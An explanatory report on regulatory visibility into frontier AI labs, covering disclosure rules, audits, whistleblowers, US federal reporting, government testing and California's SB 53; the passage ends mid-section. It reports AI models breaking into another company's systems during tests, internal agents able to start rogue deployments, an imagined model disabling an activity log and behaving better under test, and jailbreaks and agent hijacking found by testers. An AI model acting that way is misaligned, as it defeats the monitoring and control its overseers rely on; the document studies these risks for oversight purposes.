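# How regulators can see into frontier AI development: disclosure, monitoring and whistleblowers

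## What regulators need to know about AI labs and how they can find out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. These companies hold most of what a government would need to know to regulate the models: what a new model can do, how the company tested it, who can use it and what has gone wrong. Regulatory visibility is a regulator's ability to learn what it needs to know about the activity it governs. Regulators had trouble getting information from industry long before AI. In *Seeking Truth for Power* (2004), Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson called information the lifeblood of regulatory policy and wrote that industry has this information but gains nothing by sharing facts that will lead to costly rules.

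The word "frontier" has a looser meaning in research than in law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to highly capable models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition includes models that only might be dangerous because developers have to take many precautions before anyone knows what a model can do. A statute needs something measurable, so lawmakers usually use the amount of computation that goes into training, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which legal duties apply. It is a rough proxy for capability, since better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model. American state laws also place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

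### Danger before release

Product regulation mostly starts when a product reaches the market, which can be too late for frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues explained that a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly during training as developers add computation and data, but particular abilities can improve quite suddenly. Their examples were modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledged that researchers dispute the effect. Developers also can't test a general-purpose model on every task. A company may therefore have a model with a dangerous ability before it knows about that ability, and a thief could already copy the model.

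Testing carries its own risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety tests, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Then there is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release or without any release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the most advanced systems to go to work first inside the companies that build them, and some never to leave. Such a model may differ a good deal from its public sibling. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, noted that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them change code or launch training runs. If such a model has gone wrong, it could skew safety research,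 plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the training data of its successor, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

The worst case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to stop it in time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, assessed this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made such a deployment hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change within months. Testing a model just before release is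 too late to catch risks that arise while the developer uses it internally, which is why METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest.

Outsiders have little information about a model while a company keeps it internal. Once the company sells the model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, regardless of what the company discloses. Kwon and Casper pointed out that an internal model produces no such evidence, and regulators cannot discover on their own that it exists.

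### What a regulator would ask

The useful facts begin before training does. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, listed what a company could report ahead of a large run:

- the start and end dates, and the expected FLOP
- what is in the training data, for instance biological sequences
- the capability level the company expects, and how it will watch for surprises
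- where the computing cluster stands and who owns it
- the physical, personnel and computer security around the run
- which internal and external teams will test the model, and how many weeks they will have

Regulators can check several of these answers against one another. Computation, data and training time together roughly predict a model's capability, so a company that reports an enormous training run but a modest model would need to explain the mismatch. Belfield also thought reporting would be a light burden, because a company about to start such a run already has all of this information.

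Once staff start using a model, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report which tasks it performs internally, how long it runs without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They would also ask what safeguards surround the model and whether anyone has tried to defeat them. For capabilities, they suggest new benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They count a model as internally deployed even if the company also sells it. If the definition covered only models that the developer alone can use, a model would drop out of the reports on the day it went on sale, even if it were still doing the same sensitive work inside the company.

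Regulators also need to know about incidents, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or an agent getting around its restrictions.

### The 2023 proposal

Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed three building blocks for regulation: safety standards, visibility for regulators, and ways to enforce the standards. They named three mechanisms for visibility. The first is a disclosure regime, a set of rules that require companies to give information to the public or, in confidence, to a regulator. The second is monitoring, in which a regulator or outside party gathers information without relying on the company's word alone, for example through inspection, testing or audit. The third is protection for whistleblowers, current or former workers who report wrongdoing or danger to managers,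 a regulator or the public.

They then described four ways regulators could get information. Governments could set up a framework for companies to voluntarily share documents about their models and how they built them. Governments could also make such reports compulsory, as American securities law does with companies' annual and quarterly accounts. Regulators could audit companies against established safety and risk-management frameworks, directly or through third parties. And the law could protect people who report safety-critical information to the authorities.

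Anderljung and colleagues paired the proposal with a warning that every report creates another copy of information that a criminal or a hostile state might want. They urged regulators to demand only what they clearly need, limit how long they keep it, guard it well and show it to few people. This is sensible, but a regulator that keeps little information has little to compare with when a later report looks odd.

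### Who should report what to whom

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed who should receive which information, a question the 2023 proposal had left open. Developers would tell only the government about a model's architecture, computation and training data, and about current or planned training runs, because competitors could exploit these details. They would report risk assessments, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and incidents, including near misses, to the government, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society.

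Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but not how the company built the model, and the version for competitors and experts could omit the company's name. Kolt and colleagues conceded that the line between what to share with competitors and what to withhold is not always clear. Competitors should see new safeguards but not new capabilities, and a new method for making a model behave as its developer intends is both.

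Kolt and colleagues foresaw several reasons for companies to resist, among them trade secrets, reputation and the fear that rivals would not take part. Legal liability is the most troublesome. If a company must disclose safety test results that can be used against it in court, it may test less. That would be worse than a missing report, because nobody would have the information. They suggested safe harbors, which shield a company from liability that arises from its reporting, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A safe harbor removes the legal reason to avoid testing but not the commercial one, which is that a bad result can delay a launch.

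### What a company shares, hides and does not know

Facts about an AI company fall into three groups: those it knows and will share, those it knows and would rather hide, and those it does not know itself. The value of each method of getting information depends largely on which of these groups it can reveal.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for March and is willing to tell the regulator. In May its engineers start using an early version of the model for coding, and the model switches off the activity log on a server. An engineer files a ticket, but a manager who does not want to delay the launch marks it as an ordinary software bug. Meanwhile, the model has learned to behave better whenever it recognizes a test, and nobody at Larkfield has checked for that.

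Regulators could use a form to collect the date and size of a training run. They would learn about an engineer's internal ticket if the engineer reported it or an auditor could search the ticket system. They would learn how the model behaves in tests only if someone ran new and better tests.

| Route | Facts the company will share | Facts it would rather hide | Facts it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
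| Voluntary disclosure | Yes | No | No |
| Mandatory reporting | Yes, and in comparable form | Sometimes, if lying is risky | Only if the law also makes the company look |
| Audit, inspection and outside testing | Yes, with a check on accuracy | Often, if the auditor chooses what to examine | Yes, given the model itself and enough time |
| Whistleblowing | Rarely needed | Yes, if someone inside sees the problem and speaks | Only what staff know and managers do not |

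Penalties cannot remove the limit on disclosure shown in the last column. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that developers can disclose only what they know, and that they do not fully understand their own technology. Outsiders can find problems that developers have missed. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Many testers get less time. Some told Axios that they now have days with a model before release, down from weeks. Competitors can also help because different companies' models often share a weakness, which is a good argument for letting developers see one another's reports.

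Audits are less reliable when a company wants to conceal something. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and the auditor can rule out serious deception only at the highest level. The paper judges the top two levels not yet feasible. METR's 2026 exercise shows how much access companies currently give voluntarily. The four companies gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models and much private information, and had no right to approve the final report. But any of them could have withdrawn without public notice, and they could redact their own non-public information. METR also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and said that its need for good relations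 with the companies had influenced its judgment calls.

Kwon and Casper noted that before reporting a problem, an insider must recognize it, understand that it matters to a regulator, and accept the risk to their career. The law may not help, because many whistleblower statutes protect only reports of illegal conduct. As Bommasani and colleagues pointed out, a company that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Their findings suggest that programs work better when they pay rewards, protect and advise the people who come forward, accept anonymous reports, and have enough staff and money. Because every case involves a whistleblower, the study cannot show how many people in the same position kept quiet.

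### Public or confidential, routine or after the fact

A disclosure rule also has to specify who can see the information. Bommasani and colleagues favored publication in many cases, because journalists, academics and ordinary users are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources. Brundage and colleagues argued that many of the important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret, which suggests that publication alone is not enough. Confidentiality can also protect companies that report problems. A company that tells the government about a problem common to its industry may bring regulation on everyone, and its competitors can punish it for that. Coglianese and colleagues concluded that total transparency would reduce what governments learn, though they recognized that confidential communication invites bias and regulatory capture.

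Most proposals therefore combine public and confidential disclosure, with summaries for the public and detail for the regulator. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage severe risks from their models. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The agency needs enough staff to review these confidential reports carefully, because outsiders can't see them to catch what it misses.

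When regulators get information matters as much as who reads it. Routine powers don't depend on suspicion. Companies file reports every quarter, and inspectors visit whether or not something has happened. A subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testimony, usually comes once an investigator has a reason to ask. It can obtain information that a company would never volunteer. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), quoted by Coglianese and colleagues, the Supreme Court described a power to get information from the people best placed to give it and "most interested in not doing so". But an investigator has to know whom to ask and what to ask for. Kwon and Casper found the same weakness in a proposed federal law that would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, because officials cannot request anything from a developer they do not know the law covers. At Larkfield,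 a subpoena would probably uncover the engineer's ticket, but only some months after the model had done something worse than switch off a log.

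## US federal reporting of large training runs, and testing by agreement

Officials can't question a frontier developer unless they know that it exists and is training a large model. To give officials this information, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their largest training runs, and it lasted until January 2025. Since then, the federal government has relied mainly on agreements under which its staff test new models.

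### The 2023 order

A president needs authority from Congress to impose a reporting duty. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. It allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony.

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered companies that were developing or intended to develop "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. These companies had to report:

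- current and planned training, and the physical and computer security around it
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was supposed to write guidance for red-team tests. In the meantime, companies had to hand over test results on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication, but only if they had run such tests.

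Anyone with a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order also directed Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies, rather than developers, would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could aid cyberattacks.

The order set the initial thresholds, but Commerce could set its own and had to keep them up to date. Commerce proposed a few changes in September 2024.

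| Trigger for a report | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Over 10^26 operations | The same |
| Training mainly on biological sequences | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20 operations per second |
| Network within the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second, in a single data center | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no single-site condition |

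### The quarterly rule

On January 26, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), would have made this reporting quarterly. A company would email the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer.

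A company with nothing more to report would still have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing reports. This requirement is useful because the bureau could not otherwise tell whether a company that stopped reporting had also stopped training large models.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year answering. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

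Very little is public about what the companies reported. The Defense Production Act forbids publication of such answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. The bureau confirmed that it had collected information through the survey, but the proposed rule contains none of the results. It states only that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) likewise described the duties as applying to systems more advanced than any that then existed. The first reports therefore probably covered plans, security and hardware more than finished models.

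The choice of statute also affected what the government could ask. To justify collecting safety results, the bureau argued that the armed forces would build these models into their equipment and had to know whether the models were reliable, and that the country had to prepare for enemies who used them. That reasoning fits tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons well, but it would be harder to apply to other tests, such as whether a model manipulates its users.

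President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Commerce had not finalized the quarterly reporting rule, and Congress had never passed a reporting duty specific to AI, so nothing else required developers to keep reporting.

### What a computing report reveals

The thresholds for clusters and training runs fit together. A leading AI chip of the period could perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster at the threshold had about 100,000 of them:

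10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5 chips

Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If training achieves 40% of the theoretical speed, the cluster delivers 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and a run at the reporting threshold takes about a month:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

Whether a training run reaches the reporting threshold depends on how the company counts operations. The proposed rule specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. If a company could count that as one, a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would count as 0.8 × 10^26 and stay under the threshold.

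A cluster a tenth of the size would need about 290 days for the same run. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but the developer would still have to report the run. Runs that cross the biological threshold are much harder to detect by monitoring hardware. The large cluster could perform 10^23 operations in 42 minutes, and 1,000 chips could do it in about three days. A list of large clusters would not reveal a project that small, so the government would have to rely on what the developer reported unless it could verify how people used their chips.

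Larkfield, the imaginary developer, plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations for March, which would take about 87 days on the threshold cluster. Under the proposed rule, it would have notified the bureau by the previous October 15 if it had already planned the run. Officials would then have known who was training, roughly how much computation the run would take, and, after a round of questions, how Larkfield protected the weights.

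They would not have known what the model could do, because computation is only a rough guide to capability. They would have learned more from red-team results, but Larkfield would have chosen and run those tests itself. When its model switched off a server's activity log in May, Larkfield would not have had to send a notice, because the quarterly notices concerned training runs and clusters. The bureau might have discovered the incident by asking the right question, but it would have needed some luck, because Larkfield's own records described the incident as an ordinary software bug.

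### Can a fixed threshold last?

Critics of compute thresholds object that better algorithms make any fixed number out of date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25, and the new model's developer would have nothing to report. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, which a training threshold does not count.

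Defenders reply that the threshold only has to identify companies that warrant further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended using compute thresholds as an initial filter and other methods to judge the risk. Leading developers tend to use their efficiency gains for larger runs, so the filter should continue to identify them. The 2023 order also required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly.

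This is a good reply if the regulator wants to know who is at the frontier, but a weaker one if it wants to know who has a model that can help make a weapon, because the weapon is just as dangerous when the model is cheaper to train. There are also reasons to move the threshold in either direction. The bureau expected its updates to limit how many more companies had to report, which implies raising the threshold as training runs grew, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

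### Government testers

The US government's body for testing AI models started as the AI Safety Institute, within NIST. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a mandate that put more weight on innovation and national security. It has since become CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing. Its British counterpart grew out of a government taskforce in 2023 and has been called the AI Security Institute since 2025.

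Both get access to unreleased models by agreement. The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies. In May 2026 the center also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

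The testers have found problems that the companies had missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) described two security flaws that the American center found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer systems available to it in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with access to safeguard prototypes that the public could not see, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

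The British institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards, in every system it had tested. But they were getting harder to find. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A training-run report could not have revealed any of this, and the companies did not know all of it.

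A company that declines to cooperate faces no penalty under such an agreement. The testers can still study whatever the company releases, as the American center did in 2025 with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose model weights anyone can download. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. But testers who want to study a closed model without its developer's help must wait for the release and then use the same product as any customer, with its safeguards switched on. They cannot test a model that the company keeps internal.

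The American center is also small and easy to redirect. CNN reported that it had less than $15 million a year and a staff of about 30, and that some officials wanted to move testing to the National Security Agency. No law sets out its duties, including its agreements with companies, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June 2026 administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November they had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The government may still be learning a lot from the tests, but without public reports outsiders can no longer judge how much.

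### The voluntary framework of 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on frontier models, on June 2, 2026. It asks developers to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. An earlier outline allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order focuses on cyberattack capabilities and rules out any licensing requirement.

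The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026). Most of what is known about it comes from unnamed people briefed on White House meetings. They told Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models. During the review, the government would limit which employees could use a model and keep detailed logs of access. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which leaves out most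 of the period when a developer uses a model internally.

The Congressional Research Service saw three possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks.

In practice, companies may find it hard to decline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. KQ2 reported that officials worried users could get around the model's safeguards, and that the ban forced Anthropic to withdraw both Fable and a more restricted related model, Mythos. Later that month OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

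The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary program had become a licensing system in practice, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise called it voluntary in name only. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory system that lacked support in a statute. A statute does authorize export controls, but Congress did not write it to govern safety tests.

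Pressure of this kind probably leads developers to submit more models for government testing. It could also make them less candid, since a developer that volunteers evidence of a dangerous capability may be unable to launch on schedule. A secret framework makes this worse because the developer can't predict how officials will respond.

### No general duty to report danger

*Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, no federal law required AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behavior by their models. Some older laws apply to particular cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. State laws require notice when certain personal data leaks, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives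 customers about safety. But a company that sees alarming behavior in its own tests, with no leak and no injured customer, may have no clear duty to tell the public, and Larkfield's missing log would be such a case.

The final White House AI framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to sources cited in Axios's *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, said voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious cases, and more visibility into internal deployment, according to LawAI.

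Members of Congress have proposed several remedies, but none had become law by the autumn. One bill would make companies report dangerous behavior, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Merken and Scarcella reported that its sponsor described the bill as a way to catch such behavior early and raise the alarm.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, may be the most ambitious proposal in the House. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* in July that it could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. One measure would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. Other proposals would protect whistleblowers or override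 state AI laws.

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a different approach, which would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). This power would work well once officials suspected a problem, but an incident-reporting duty would be more useful for problems that only the developer knew about, because the developer would have to report them without being asked.

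On October 7 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI legislation in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They include a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The principles are a framework for Congress to work from, so they do not yet require anything of developers.

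## California's SB 53: published safety plans and confidential reports

By the autumn of 2026, Congress had not passed a general reporting duty for AI developers, but California had. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of that year. The act requires frontier developers to publish some information about their safety work and to report other information confidentially to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters.

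### The reasoning behind the law

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That year Newsom also asked three experts to lead a working group on how California should govern frontier AI. In the group's June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues described their approach as "trust but verify".

Bommasani and colleagues argued that because developers have most of the expertise, the state should use it and set standards for what they publish about their systems. They found that the industry had not settled on such norms by itself. Because a company's account of its own safety can be mistaken or flattering, they also wanted independent checks, and recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators. They recommended a system for reporting harm after release as well, because even a perfectly designed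 safety policy would not prevent every accident. Their case studies of consumer products and energy supported both using the industry's knowledge and having others check its claims. They took no position on any particular bill.

Legislators amended SB 53 in ways that left it relying more on trust in developers than on verification of their claims. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing in September 2025, lists the changes made in response to opponents. Legislators removed independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, and public disclosure of companies' risk assessments for models they use internally. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the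 Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the 2023 federal order. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. A model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and meets the definition.

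A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, if it intends to use that much computation. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue would not qualify as large. It would still have to publish a basic report with each release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller one that ignores these duties.

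SB 53 does not require developers to register. Commerce's proposed rule would have made Larkfield, the imaginary developer, give notice of its March training run. Under SB 53, even if Larkfield had $2 billion in revenue last year, which would make it a large developer in California, it would not have to tell the state that it is training a model, how much computation it is using or when it expects to finish.

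The thresholds may change. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company falls under them. The legislature would have to amend the law to make any change.

### What a developer must publish

The safety framework that a large developer must publish deals with catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

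- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from a model repeating information that is already available elsewhere in much the same form. It also doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

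The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, and handles the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. According to the Assembly committee, a developer has to explain "whether and how" it manages these risks, so a company could apparently comply by writing that it uses no outside assessors.

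Once a company publishes its framework, however, its commitments are legally binding, and each breach can cost up to $1 million, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). This gives published promises some force, but it also rewards vagueness, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing" than a promise to test every model for 20 days. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

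Developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers must give the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions, plus a website and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did under their framework. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model.

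SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Giving an outside tester access doesn't count. A model used only inside the company therefore never needs a report, however capable it is.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time are exempt. Suppose Larkfield announces that it records everything its internal models do. If its executives know that a model has switched off a log, the statement is probably a violation. If a manager labeled the engineer's ticket an "ordinary software bug" and the executives know only that, Larkfield has a plausible defense.

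Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for a large developer. It is a far smaller share for the biggest companies, which would probably care more about the embarrassment of a lawsuit than about the fine.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

A separate duty in SB 53 covers models that stay inside the company. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. As Charnock and colleagues pointed out, the law does not define what belongs in the summary. Larkfield could perhaps meet the requirement with a page stating that the company assessed the risk and considered it low.

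A useful summary would let an official check that conclusion. Charnock and colleagues sorted the questions into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Some, such as how long a model works without human steering, came up earlier. The table below adds others from their list, with answers Larkfield might give.

| Question | Larkfield's imaginary answer | What an official could infer |
|---|---|---|
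| How is the internal model related to the public ones? | It is a version of our public model that does not refuse requests | Which safety training it has had, and which it lacks |
| What share of internal computation goes to models reserved for internal use? | 70%, up from 40% last quarter | AI may be taking over the company's research quickly |
| Does the model behave differently when it recognizes a test? | We have not checked | Good results on other safety tests deserve less trust |
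| What may the model not do? | Put code into use without human approval, or change its own weights | What would count as a breach |
| Who can use it? | About 400 engineers | How many people could misuse it |
| What happens if it behaves badly? | The security team reviews the case within a day | Whether anyone has a plan |

The computation figure matters because a model can do much more with more computation, even if its training has not changed. An official with two of these summaries would see the share jump from 40% to 70% and could ask why. The answer about tests is useful even though Larkfield knows nothing, because asking the question exposes the gap. The benchmark scores that Charnock and colleagues also want may reveal less because, as they conceded, the most capable models may score near the maximum.

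### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If they find that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police and not Cal OES. The statute recognizes four kinds of incident:

- **Theft or tampering:** "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury"
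- **Catastrophe:** "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- **Loss of control:** "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- **Deception:** a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

The deception category excludes deception that occurs in tests designed to provoke it. Without this exception, companies would have to report safety tests that succeeded in provoking deception, and might run fewer of them.

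Deception is also the only category that can apply before someone gets hurt or a catastrophe happens. If a criminal group copied the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, the developer would not have to report the theft until the group used the model to injure somebody. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that limiting some categories to incidents with actual harm was a deliberate concession to the bill's opponents. A year later, the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considered it unclear whether OpenAI had been required to report the intrusion into Hugging Face, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

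Larkfield's missing activity log shows how many conditions the deception category contains. The model switched off the log during ordinary work, not in a test, and this reduced the company's monitoring. It probably used a deceptive technique if it hid the change, but probably not if it turned the log off openly to free up disk space. Larkfield would then have to decide whether the behavior materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and its own staff could disagree about that. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that has filed the event as a bug can argue that it has not yet discovered an incident.

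The report can be brief. It must give the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. Developers don't have to explain the cause or what they have done about it, and later updates are optional.

Members of the public can report incidents too, but Cal OES is required to review only the reports from developers.

### Who sees the information

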